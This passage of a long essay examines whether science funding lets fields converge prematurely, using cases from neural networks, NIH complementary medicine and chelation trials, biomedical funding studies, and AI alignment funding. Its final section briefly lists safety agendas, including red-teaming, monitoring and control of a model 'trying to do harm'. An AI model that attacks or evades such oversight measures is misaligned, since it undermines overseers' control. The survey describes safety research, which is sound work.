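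Hinton directed the programme until 2013. Its early members included LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) adds that members joined by invitation and also included neuroscientists, physicists, psychologists and engineers.

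Divided equally among fifteen people, $10 million over ten years is about $67,000 each per year, too little to run a laboratory. Much of the funding's value lay in bringing the members together and training newcomers. The first summer school, in 2005, took 28 students for a week. The programme of the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) included tutorials by Hinton and Bengio on networks with many layers, as well as tutorials on how people perceive depth and lightness. CIFAR gave scattered researchers something like the clustering that helped minorities in Heydari Fard's simulation.

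Hinton credits Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council as well as CIFAR for supporting neural network research, so accounts that describe CIFAR as practically the only willing funder go too far. He had spent 1998 to 2001 setting up a computational neuroscience unit at University College London, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

Results came quickly. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues published papers in *Neural Computation* and *Science* that University of Toronto Magazine treats as the start of the modern era. The researchers trained deep networks, which have many layers, one layer at a time. Each layer learned to capture patterns in the output of the layer below, and the researchers then adjusted the whole network. A breakthrough in speech recognition followed in 2009. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network now called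 AlexNet in the leading image recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Large technology companies soon began hiring people who could build such networks.

### Whether faster computers would have revived it anyway

Hinton says deep networks work well with a lot of data and computing power, plus a few technical tricks. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips made for video games and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs that other researchers had collected. CIFAR paid for neither the chips nor most of the data. In 1987 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 million in 1987 would have cost $10 in 2012. Toronto Life dates the change to about 2009, when computers could handle enough data.

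Neural networks would almost certainly have come back without CIFAR. The main ideas behind AlexNet were older than the CIFAR programme. AlexNet used back-propagation and a design that LeCun had developed at Bell Labs, and it did not use the layer-by-layer training of 2006. In 2011 Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, outside the programme, used deep networks trained on graphics chips to win a contest in recognising traffic signs.

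Without CIFAR's programme, neural networks might have come back later. Faster chips were equally available to people working on other methods, and someone had to think a large neural network was worth running on them. The "technical tricks" came from people with years of practice, several of whom the programme supported or trained. It seems plausible that the delay would have lasted a few years, but not decades. Companies now spend so much on the technology that avoiding even a one-year delay would have justified spending $10 million. But a fair estimate of the return on such bets would also have to count CIFAR's less famous programmes.

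### The four tests applied to the two declines

Neural networks were a credible alternative in the 1960s, when the Navy and the Army funded them and able researchers had built working machines. But the research became severely underfunded. No complete record of grants exists, but the Minos group's money ran out and Rosenblatt could not get funding for a large project.

It is hard to say whether neural network research declined for lack of funding or because of the evidence against it. Machines with one trainable layer had a reasonably fair test and failed it. Networks with more layers had not been fairly tested, because ARPA's preference for symbolic AI and a careless reading of Minsky and Papert kept most people from trying them. The first decline was therefore partly premature.

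The second decline looks more like a justified consensus. Other methods did better on the data and computers of the 1990s, and researchers were right to use them for practical tasks. Their mistake was to keep treating the result as final while the cost of computing fell. Neural networks later proved better by a wide margin.

### The field after its success

Critics now worry that neural networks are crowding out other approaches. Lu and colleagues found that the keywords of computer science papers had become more concentrated since 2017, and they point out that today's dominant approach was a minority programme for decades. In their data, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to over 55 percent in 2025. Citations also became more unequal, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. Across the 73,089 peer reviews they examined, reviewers' confidence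 in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. However, most of the conferences in that sample contributed reviews only from 2023 onwards, so a change in the mix of conferences may explain part of the fall.

They describe the researchers who switch into AI as mid-career, which is doubtful. The probability of switching peaks 31.8 years after a person's first paper, when most people are well into their fifties.

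The claim that each breakthrough exhausts its ideas faster than the last is the weakest part of the study. For each period between breakthroughs, Lu and colleagues fitted a curve that rises, levels off and then declines to the number of nouns in active use. The curve has six parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has at most six annual values. A curve that flexible will fit almost any short series, so the fit is weak evidence that ideas are running out.

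Much of the result of their peer review simulation also follows from its assumptions. The simulated reviewers penalise a paper 7.5 times as heavily for its distance from their own taste as for its distance from the author's expertise, which is the simulation's measure of poor quality. The five prolific scientists start with similar interests and write about a third of the papers, and under the strictest rule they also do roughly a third of the reviewing. With reviewers like these, accepted papers are bound to cluster around the prolific scientists' interests.

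The study has no data on funding and does not identify any approach that lost it, so it lacks the evidence needed for the four tests. Its AI category also includes fuzzy logic, data mining and recommender systems, so growth in AI papers does not necessarily mean that research converged on neural networks.

Lu and colleagues argue that even a field that concentrates efficiently should keep some variety, because nobody can predict which ideas the next breakthrough will need. The history of neural networks supports this, and suggests that keeping variety need not cost much. Symbolic AI had most of the money for decades, but a few scattered groups were enough to keep neural network research alive until it overtook symbolic AI. The overall concentration of keywords, which the study measured, may therefore matter less than whether a few people are still funded to work on unfashionable ideas, which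 it did not.

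## What the US government's complementary medicine programme found

The US Congress has set aside money every year since 1991 for research on complementary medicine, which covers treatments outside conventional medicine such as herbal remedies and acupuncture. That funding has been more secure than the modest grants neural network research survived on, which funders could easily have refused. Most of the famous treatments did no better than a placebo in the programme's large trials. Histories of dissenters who won leave out cases like this, so the programme is a useful check on the argument for funding minority approaches.

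### How Congress created the programme

In October 1991 Congress gave the NIH $2 million to set up an office to investigate "promising unconventional medical practices", according to NCCIH, the office's successor. Politicians had pushed for the office. Tom Harkin, an Iowa senator, was a leading figure on the subcommittee that sets the NIH's budget, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary. Berkley Bedell, an Iowa congressman who believed that cow colostrum had cured his Lyme disease, supported him, according to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia.

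Eminent scientists objected to the office. Paul Berg, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told the Senate that it was "an embarrassment to serious scientists". For 1998 the House of Representatives and the Clinton administration wanted to cut its budget from $12 million to $7.5 million, while the Senate wanted $13 million. The committee reconciling the two chambers' figures proposed $20 million, as Smaglik reported in *Office of Alternative Medicine Gets Unexpected Boost*. A year later Congress turned the office into a centre with a budget of $50 million and more freedom to start its own projects. It is now called the National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH).

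The annual budgets that NCCIH lists for 1992 to 2024 add up to about $3.3 billion, without adjusting for inflation. Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) gives $170.4 million for each of the next two years, bringing the total to almost $3.7 billion. The money set aside each year is still a small share of the NIH's budget, about 0.36 percent in 2026.

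Other parts of the NIH also fund research on complementary medicine. NCCIH's *Complementary and Alternative Medicine Funding by NIH Institute/Center* puts the centre's spending on such research at $144 million in 2023. The institutes for cancer, heart disease, diabetes, ageing and environmental health together spent $231 million. The field therefore no longer depends entirely on its protected budget, although some of this research would probably have been done even if it were not classed as complementary medicine.

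### Herbs, supplements and needles

The centre's reputation rests on a few large trials, most of which it funded jointly with other institutes. In the Ginkgo Evaluation of Memory study, published in 2008, researchers gave 3,069 people aged 75 or over either ginkgo extract or a placebo twice a day and followed them for about six years. Dementia developed in 277 people on ginkgo and 246 on placebo. Chance could explain the difference, but the result makes a useful protective effect very unlikely.

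Glucosamine and chondroitin are supplements that people take for worn joints. In a trial published in 2006, 1,583 people with painful knees took one of the supplements, both together, the prescription painkiller celecoxib or a placebo for 24 weeks. Pain fell by at least 20 percent in 60 percent of the people on placebo, 64 to 67 percent of those on the supplements, and 70 percent of those on celecoxib. Only celecoxib was clearly better than placebo. Among patients who started with moderate to severe pain, however, 79 percent improved this much on the combination, compared with 54 percent on placebo. Subgroup results like this are often flukes, because researchers who examine enough subgroups will usually find one that looks impressive.

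The St John's wort trial of 2002 is harder to interpret. Researchers gave 340 adults with major depression St John's wort, a placebo or the established antidepressant sertraline for eight weeks. Neither St John's wort nor sertraline did better than the placebo on the main measures. Since sertraline is a proven drug, the trial may have been unable to detect a benefit from either treatment.

Of the treatments tested, acupuncture did best. In a 2004 trial of 570 people with arthritic knees, real acupuncture beat a sham version after 26 weeks, by about 3 points on a 68-point scale of physical function and less than 1 point on a 20-point pain scale. A trial reported in 2009 compared needles, toothpicks pressed against the skin, and usual care alone in 638 people with chronic back pain. The toothpicks worked as well as the needles, and after eight weeks 60 percent of people who had either treatment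 could function noticeably better, compared with 39 percent of those who had only their usual care. Something about the treatment seems to help, but the traditional theory of where to put the needles probably has little to do with it.

### An unexpected benefit from chelation

Chelation therapy uses EDTA, a chemical that binds to metals such as lead so that the body can excrete them. Some doctors had also used it to treat clogged arteries for more than 50 years without proof that it worked, according to *Effect of disodium EDTA chelation regimen on cardiovascular events* (Lamas, Goertz and colleagues, 2013). Several small randomised trials had found no benefit, but the NIH considered the lack of a definitive answer a public health problem and paid for a large trial, according to *Multivitamins After Myocardial Infarction in Patients With Diabetes* (Ujueta, Lamas and colleagues, 2025).

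The Trial to Assess Chelation Therapy (TACT) enrolled 1,708 people aged 50 or over who had survived a heart attack. They received 40 infusions of either EDTA or a placebo. Half of each group also received high-dose vitamins, because chelation doctors believed these helped. The researchers then counted the patients who died, had another heart attack or a stroke, had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, or went into hospital with unstable chest pain.

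At least one of these things happened to 222 people on EDTA (26 percent) and 261 on placebo (30 percent), according to the American College of Cardiology's *Effect of Disodium EDTA Chelation Regimen on CV Events* (2013). The risk was 18 percent lower on EDTA. If EDTA did nothing, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3.5 percent of the time.

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, thought the trial was unreliable, according to a summary in Journal Watch (2013). More than 60 percent of the patients had enrolled at alternative medicine clinics, and he doubted that these clinics could run a good trial. He was more worried that 174 people on placebo had withdrawn their consent, compared with 115 on EDTA. Side effects normally cause more withdrawals from the treatment group, so Nissen suspected that patients or staff had worked out who was getting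 EDTA and who was getting placebo.

The trial did not count anything that happened to patients after they withdrew, so the uneven withdrawals alone would not have favoured EDTA. Guessing which treatment a patient was receiving could have favoured it, because much of the apparent benefit came from fewer procedures to restore blood flow, and the decision to have one depends partly on the doctor's and patient's judgement.

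Gervasio Lamas, who led the trial, defended its main measure in an interview with the Association of Health Care Journalists, *Was a study of chelation fatally flawed or just countercultural?* (2013). He pointed out that Nissen was chairing the steering committee of a cholesterol drug trial that used the same measure, and he blamed the criticism on "bias against chelation therapy". He was right that cardiologists routinely use such measures, although the choice of measure matters more when people may have guessed the treatment. Lamas and his colleagues were cautious about the result, and Healio's *TACT* (2013) quotes them as saying that it was not enough to support routine use.

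### The second chelation trial

The benefit had looked largest in people with diabetes. *Chelation*, a review sympathetic to the treatment, puts their reduction in risk at 39 percent. The researchers therefore ran a second trial, TACT2, at 88 sites in the United States and Canada, enrolling only people who had diabetes and had survived a heart attack. They reported the results in 2024.

| | First trial (2013) | Second trial (2024) |
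| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients compared | 1,708 | 959, all with diabetes |
| Had an event on EDTA | 26% | 35.6% |
| Had an event on placebo | 30% | 35.7% |
| Estimated change in risk | 18% lower | 7% lower |
| Margin of error | 31% to 1% lower | 24% lower to 16% higher |

In the second trial, 84 people died in each group, even though the EDTA infusions did remove lead. The median level in patients' blood fell from 9.03 to 3.46 micrograms per litre on EDTA and barely changed on placebo (Lamas, Anstrom and colleagues, 2024, *Edetate Disodium-Based Chelation for Patients With a Previous Myocardial Infarction and Diabetes*). The vitamins did not help either. Ujueta and colleagues counted 175 events among the 500 people who took them and the same number among the 500 who did not.

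The second trial's margin of error excludes the 39 percent benefit that had justified running it, but not the 18 percent benefit the first trial found overall. The American College of Cardiology's *Trial to Assess Chelation Therapy 2* (2024) still concludes that no one should receive chelation after a heart attack, with or without diabetes, because diabetics had seemed to gain the most. Nobody has repeated the trial in people without diabetes, but the only evidence for treating them is now one disputed result, which is too little to justify 40 infusions.

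The researchers suggested that chelation might have been less useful by the second trial because Americans and Canadians had less lead in their blood and more of the patients were taking effective new diabetes drugs. Both changes also apply to patients today, so neither explanation gives them a reason to choose chelation.

### Whether the money was wasted

The medical blogger known as Orac complained that the government had spent $30 million on the first chelation trial only because quacks were using the treatment (*In which Orac gets even more shrill and brutal about chelation therapy*, 2013). The sum was about a quarter of the centre's budget in the year the trial began, and about three times what the Canadian neural network programme reportedly cost over ten years.

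Defenders of the programme reply that a negative result is valuable if many people use the treatment. Americans were spending $34 billion a year on complementary medicine by 2009, according to Knowledge (XXG), another copy of Wikipedia. If the centre's trials persuaded people to cut even 1 percent of that spending, those people would save $340 million a year, about twice what the centre now costs. *Chelation therapy may result in small reduction of risk of CV events* (Medical Xpress, 2013) quotes the editorial in which even Nissen wanted the first chelation trial published, because doctors can still learn from failed trials.

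But the savings depend on people changing their behaviour, and American companies can sell supplements without first proving that they work. A misleading positive result may also encourage people to use a treatment. Chelation clinics could cite the first trial for eleven years before the second appeared.

The programme's defenders have a reasonable case for testing treatments that many people use. That case has little to do with premature convergence, because it would hold even if every expert were right that the treatments were useless. A funder who wants to protect a field from a wrong consensus needs some reason to think the consensus might be wrong.

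### Why minority status was not enough

Few of the centre's treatments would pass the first of the four tests. Conventional researchers took acupuncture for pain fairly seriously, and ginkgo and St John's wort at least contain active chemicals. Chelation for heart disease had few informed supporters outside the clinics that sold it. It had also received little research money, but on the third test, this was at least partly because the small trials had gone against it. None of the treatments has since proved better than conventional medicine in the centre's main trials.

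Implausible treatments are also more expensive to test than they seem. Suppose researchers test 100 treatments in trials that show a benefit for 80 percent of the treatments that work and 2.5 percent of those that don't. If 30 of the treatments work, the researchers can expect 24 true successes and about 2 false ones. If only 2 work, they can expect 1.6 true successes and 2.5 false ones, so most of their apparent successes will be false. They then have to pay for another large trial to check each one, as happened with chelation.

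Who chooses the projects matters a lot, and advocates of complementary medicine had a lot of influence over this programme. Politicians picked the field, and the main association of chelation doctors recommended the protocol for the first chelation trial. Nine seats on the centre's advisory council are for licensed practitioners of the kinds of medicine it studies. Practitioners know how to give a treatment properly, which a fair test requires, but many also earn their living from it.

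Complementary medicine was also an odd field for Congress to protect, because ginkgo, acupuncture and chelation have no theory or method in common. They are grouped together only because they fall outside conventional medicine. Researchers who share an approach can learn from a failure and try a better version, but a failed ginkgo trial doesn't help an acupuncturist.

The centre reported its failures honestly, which annoyed its founder, Harkin. In 2009 he complained that it had concentrated on "disproving things rather than seeking out and approving". *The Politics of Alt Med at NIH* notes that the original mandate, as Harkin described it, called for the "validation" of the most promising treatments, though Congress later revised the mandate. The second chelation trial is the clearest sign that the centre resisted this pressure, because the centre helped to pay for a test of its own most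 surprising success and published the disappointing result.

Failed treatments had little effect on the programme's budget, which rose from $50 million in 1999 to about $170 million in 2023. The main threat to the programme has been political. President Trump proposed abolishing the centre in his 2026 budget, as part of a plan to cut NIH funding by about 40 percent, but Congress refused. He proposed abolishing it again for 2027. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would keep the centre's funding at $170.4 million, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Wendy Weber, a naturopathic physician who had run clinical trials of herbal remedies, became the centre's director that August (NIH's *Dr. Wendy Weber to serve as director of the National Center*, 2026).

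## Star scientists' deaths and long-term grants in biomedicine

People remember the ulcer and neural network stories because the dissenters turned out to be right, and the amyloid story because so many drugs failed. Cases chosen by their outcome can't show how common premature convergence is. Suppose scientists abandoned 1,000 minority approaches over the past century, and 50 would have proved better than the dominant approach. If historians wrote about 40 of those 50 and only 10 of the other 950, their readers would conclude that dissenters are right 80 percent of the time, when the true figure would be 5 percent.

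Choosing cases this way also makes it hard to identify causes. Hostile reviewers appear in nearly every history of a field that went wrong, but they probably exist in healthy fields too, where nobody interviews the rejected applicants. Several economists and sociologists have instead studied hundreds or thousands of research topics at once, selecting them by a rule that doesn't depend on how the research turned out. Most of this work is on biomedicine, because American agencies keep unusually good records of biomedical papers and grants.

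### Subfields that lost a leader

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea. A leading scientist's death doesn't change the evidence for that scientist's approach. If research then moves in a new direction, something besides the evidence was probably keeping researchers on the old one.

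"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" covers 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession. They had won large grants, major prizes or unusually many citations. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these stars had led in the last five years of life, a search tool found other papers on the same topic by comparing their wording and keywords. Each set of related papers counted as a subfield. The 3,076 subfields were very small, with an average of about 76 papers each by the year the star died.

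Research topics tend to grow and then fade, so comparing a subfield before and after its star's death would mix the effect of the death with normal fading. Azoulay and his co-authors therefore matched these subfields with 31,142 others whose stars were still alive. For example, they matched a 1998 *Science* paper by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, with ten papers from the same journal and year. One of the ten was a paper on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, who had earned his doctorate at about the same time as Herskowitz.

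Compared with the matched subfields, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield after the death, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The total rose by about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. The co-authors' decline and the other scientists' increase both grew over time, and after five years the increase had fully offset the decline. Grants from the NIH showed the same pattern.

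Most of the growth came from newcomers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield increased by about 14 percent, while the number that did cite it showed no clear change.

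Many of the additional papers also turned out to be influential:

| Citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by people who had not worked with the star |
| --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 38% more |
| Next 4% | 26% more |
| Next 20% | 13% more |
| Third quarter | 3% more (not significant) |
| Second quarter | 1% more (not significant) |
| Bottom quarter | 3% fewer (not significant) |

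This is good evidence that capable scientists with useful ideas were staying out of these subfields for reasons other than the scientific evidence. It is also more representative than the famous cases, because nobody picked the subfields for having gone wrong. Narrowing seems to be routine in biomedical research, although an effect of 8.6 percent is far from complete lock-in.

However, the results don't show that the stars were wrong. The newcomers' work did not radically disrupt the subfields, as measured by whether later researchers cite a new paper without also citing its predecessors. The newcomers also published no more papers in total than before, so at least some of their new work replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues accept that the overall benefit to science is unclear. The effect occurred mostly when the star died relatively young, and it was largest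 where the star's research had already been losing momentum.

### What kept newcomers away

Control over funding and journals doesn't seem to explain the stars' influence. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH review panel and only three others edited a journal. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results. Critics of Alzheimer's research say supporters of amyloid did have this kind of control.

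The star's standing mattered more. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 18 percent after the death if the star had received more NIH money than the median, but by only 1 percent if the star had received less. Azoulay and his co-authors conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a towering figure. They inferred this mainly by ruling out direct control, and didn't ask any outsiders why they had stayed away. The death of a heavily funded scientist also frees grant money for others, so funding may have played a larger part than they suggest.

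Some stars' former collaborators seem to have kept newcomers out even after the star died. Among the more eminent stars, papers by non-collaborators, including newcomers, rose by 14 percent in subfields where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently served on NIH panels, but showed no clear increase where more had served. The rise was 19 percent where collaborators held a small share of the subfield's NIH money and 9 percent where they held a large one. It was 7 percent in subfields whose papers were all on very similar topics, compared with 22 percent in other subfields. These are only correlations, and chance could explain several of the differences.

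If these effects are real, losing a leader does the least to open up the fields most likely to have converged prematurely. The amyloid hypothesis had many prominent supporters who reviewed for the NIH and leading journals, so the death or retirement of any one would probably have changed little. Independent funding seems more promising for such a field than waiting for its leaders to die or retire.

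Funders should still hesitate before trying to weaken every dominant scientist. Azoulay and his co-authors point out that gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks. They therefore decline to draw policy conclusions.

### Howard Hughes investigators

Grants to people instead of projects should reduce the pressure on scientists to propose what a committee wants. The best-known test of this idea, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), examines the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research charity. The institute appointed the scientists in the study for five-year terms, let them change direction and tolerated early failure. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project over three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on the project's results.

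The study compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary federal grants. After adjustment for earlier records, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations.

Howard Hughes investigators also produced 35 percent more flops than the comparison group. Azoulay and his co-authors counted a paper as a flop if it was cited less, allowing for its age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. They took the extra flops as a sign that the investigators were doing riskier research, since a programme that merely picked rising stars should produce more hits and fewer flops.

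If total output rose by 39 percent and flops by 35 percent, flops made up about the same share of papers as before, which makes their increase less informative. The share of papers in the top 1 percent rose by about two fifths. The evidence on topics is more persuasive. The investigators' papers used newer keywords than the comparison group's, their keywords changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

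The main weakness of the comparison is that the institute chose whom to appoint. Its committee considered interviews and research plans, and may have recognised promise that a publication record doesn't reveal. The appointment also brought more money and prestige as well as more time, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. The 73 scientists were also among the best in the country, and an average laboratory given the same freedom might not do remarkable work.

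The study supports the view that project grants discourage exploration, but researchers can explore new topics without pursuing a minority approach. An Alzheimer's researcher could move from one amyloid gene to another and acquire a new set of keywords while staying within the field's leading approach. A funder worried about premature convergence would want to know how many investigators left that approach in their own field, which can't be measured from keywords.

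If ordinary grants make scientists cautious, funded research should also be less adventurous than unfunded research. Du, Head and Brede (2024), in *Integration vs segregation*, compared funded and unfunded research on 36 infectious diseases from 1995 to 2022. They treated each disease as a separate body of knowledge and looked for papers that mentioned two of them, such as HIV and tuberculosis. Funded papers mostly reinforced existing connections, while unfunded papers more often linked distant diseases. The difference shrank markedly over the period.

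This fits the idea that funders are conservative, but the measure is crude, because a paper that mentions two diseases isn't necessarily bold and a paper on a single disease may contradict everything its field believes. The comparison also counted a paper as unfunded if the database listed no funder, which may only mean that nobody recorded one. The difference may also arise because unfunded scientists choose cheaper kinds of research.

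### Agreement among connected teams

Researchers are usually confident in their field's leading approach because many papers support it. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tested whether agreement among papers is weaker evidence when the same people keep producing them.

They collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene. A separate programme had used robots to test thousands of drugs on human cells, independently of the published literature. A claim counted as replicated if the robotic tests found an effect in the same direction. Since there are only two directions, about half the claims would match by chance. In the full sample, 55.6 percent matched, rising to 60.4 percent for effects that were consistent across different cells and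 doses.

Most claims came from a single paper, so the analysis of research communities used only the 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and consistent results from the robots. A community was highly centralised if one or a few scientists appeared on most of the papers about a claim. The odds that a claim replicated were 64 percent lower in the most centralised communities than in the least centralised ones. For example, a claim with a 70 percent chance of replicating if it came from the least centralised community would have about a 46 percent chance if it came from the most centralised one.

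Even a claim with many supporting papers was about as likely to replicate as one that had appeared in a single paper if a centralised community had produced all the supporting papers. Pairs of papers that shared at least one author agreed 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs by separate teams.

Some of this centralisation seems to start early. Among 295 well-supported claims, those first confirmed by people involved in the original paper later had much more centralised communities than those first confirmed by outsiders. Danchev and colleagues suggest that outsiders may pay less attention to a claim once one group seems to own it. This resembles the reluctance to compete with a star, though their data would look the same if only one group were interested in the topic.

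These results help distinguish a justified consensus from a premature one. Ten papers from independent laboratories using different methods are much better evidence than ten from a circle of collaborators. A funder could easily ask how many separate teams produced the findings on which an approach depends. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* uses the same results to argue that scientists who share methods come to trust each other more while their confirmations become less informative. It adds that open data can make this worse, because the first good dataset or piece of software often becomes the standard.

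But small factual claims are very different from whole approaches. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* notes that a finding can be replicable and still invalid. In the amyloid dispute, few people questioned the basic facts. The disagreement was about what those facts implied for ordinary patients and which other questions deserved study, and a robot can't settle either issue. The study also has no information on who paid for the research, so it can't show that concentrated funding produces centralised communities.

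### The largest fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, argue that a field with more scientists may test fewer ideas. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they measured how unequally citations were spread and how much the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed.

Chu and Evans found that in larger fields, citations were more concentrated and the same papers stayed the most cited. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to disrupt existing work. They think researchers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known ones, which makes good new ideas hard to notice.

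Chu and Evans raise a more innocent explanation in their supplementary material. Researchers in a young field may try many directions until they find a fruitful one, and the field then grows because they found it. Time would then cause both the growth and the concentration, and the consensus would be justified. Chu and Evans say their analyses cannot rule this out.

The citation data don't show that a field's growth deprives minority approaches of money, though growth may well make it harder for new ideas to get attention. Scientists can cite a famous paper without accepting its argument. Most papers that cited Hardy and Higgins's 1992 article on amyloid did so neutrally, and scientists on every side of a dispute may cite the same statistical method. The recent history of Alzheimer's research is also a partial counterexample, because amyloid's share of the drugs in development fell as the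 field's budget grew.

Agreement among these studies should also carry a little less weight than it seems to, because several of them share authors. Azoulay and Graff Zivin co-wrote both the study of star scientists' deaths and the study of Howard Hughes investigators. James Evans co-wrote the studies of drug claims and large fields, as well as *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*. This research community is therefore rather centralised by the standard that Evans and his colleagues applied to biologists.

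### The price of a change of direction

Funders who want to broaden a field often announce money for a neglected topic and hope that scientists will switch to it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to make them switch. The NIH regularly publishes calls for applications on specific topics. According to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Myers used NIH data from 2002 to 2009 and compared the wording of each call with that of scientists' earlier abstracts to measure how far each potential applicant would have to shift their research.

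Scientists mostly applied for funding on topics close to their own. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that it took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation. Myers described a change of that size as qualitatively small. The figures imply that the usual funding was about $330,000 a year.

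The published abstract no longer gives this figure, but it still describes the switching costs as large. It also reports that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants were more productive, a benefit that may more than offset those costs. A funder who sets the topic therefore pays more but may get better applicants, so reserving money for a topic seems less wasteful than the price alone suggests.

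The estimates come from topics the NIH had already judged important. A scientist who moves to an unpopular approach also risks losing colleagues' respect and the next grant, so that kind of move could require a larger incentive. On the other hand, similar wording is only a rough guide to similar ideas, and some scientists could adopt a rival hypothesis while using the same equipment and most of the same vocabulary.

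The newcomers who entered a subfield after its star scientist died did so without any special call for applications. Many of them presumably already had suitable skills and had been held back by the star's presence rather than by the need to retrain. Funding may be an expensive way to draw researchers into a subfield when the main obstacle is a dominant figure.

The Canadian neural network programme spent about $67,000 a year per member, roughly a fifteenth of Myers's $1 million. It could spend so little partly because many of its members already believed in neural networks, so it did not have to persuade them to change direction. A funder with a limited budget will probably do better by finding scientists who already work on a minority approach and paying for their students than by trying to recruit established researchers from the leading approach.

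## Who funds AI alignment research and what it studies

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them. Unlike with neural networks and chelation, nobody knows yet which approaches will work, so the field's choices can't be judged by their results. But several groups have recently published data on who funds the research and what it studies. Most of these data cover AI safety, a broader category that also includes protecting AI systems from attack and preventing their misuse.

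### The main agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the most detailed survey of the field. It sorts a year of papers and blog posts into about 70 agendas (groups of projects with similar methods or aims) and, for most agendas, estimates how many people work on them. The table describes the best-known agendas. Here, "model" means a trained AI system, usually a large language model like the ones behind chatbots.

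| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative alignment | Train a model, check how it behaves and adjust the training, often using people's ratings of its answers | More than 500 |
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer | 100–200 on the largest branch |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find out how they misbehave | More than 100 |
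| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a finished model | More than 100 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what a model is able to do, including dangerous things | More than 100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers | 10–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Get an AI to produce code or plans that provably meet a safety specification | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work out of a model safely, even if it is trying to do harm | 5–50 |
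| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise AI on work they can't easily check, for instance by using weaker models to train stronger ones | 2–20 on that branch |
| Agent foundations | Define mathematically what an agent is and what it would mean for one to be aligned | No estimate |

The staff figures are rough guesses. The survey team spent only about two hours on each entry, and the same person can appear under several agendas. It is also debatable whether everyone working on iterative alignment is doing alignment research. AI companies use iterative alignment to make their products follow instructions, and would need most of it even if they had no interest in safety.

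The gap between practical and theoretical work is still very large. Arb Research gives no figure for agent foundations, but its estimates for the eight other theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people, or fewer if some people work on more than one.

### Where the grants come from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety, with their giving in 2025 and their expected giving in 2026. Manifund runs a website for funding projects and is one of the 13.

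| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60m | $200m | No |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | No |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | Not known | $100m | No |
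| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026 | $0 | $45m | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | No |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Yes |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It supplied about 72 percent of the listed funding in 2025, close to the 75 percent of American AI funding that ARPA provided when symbolic AI dominated the field.

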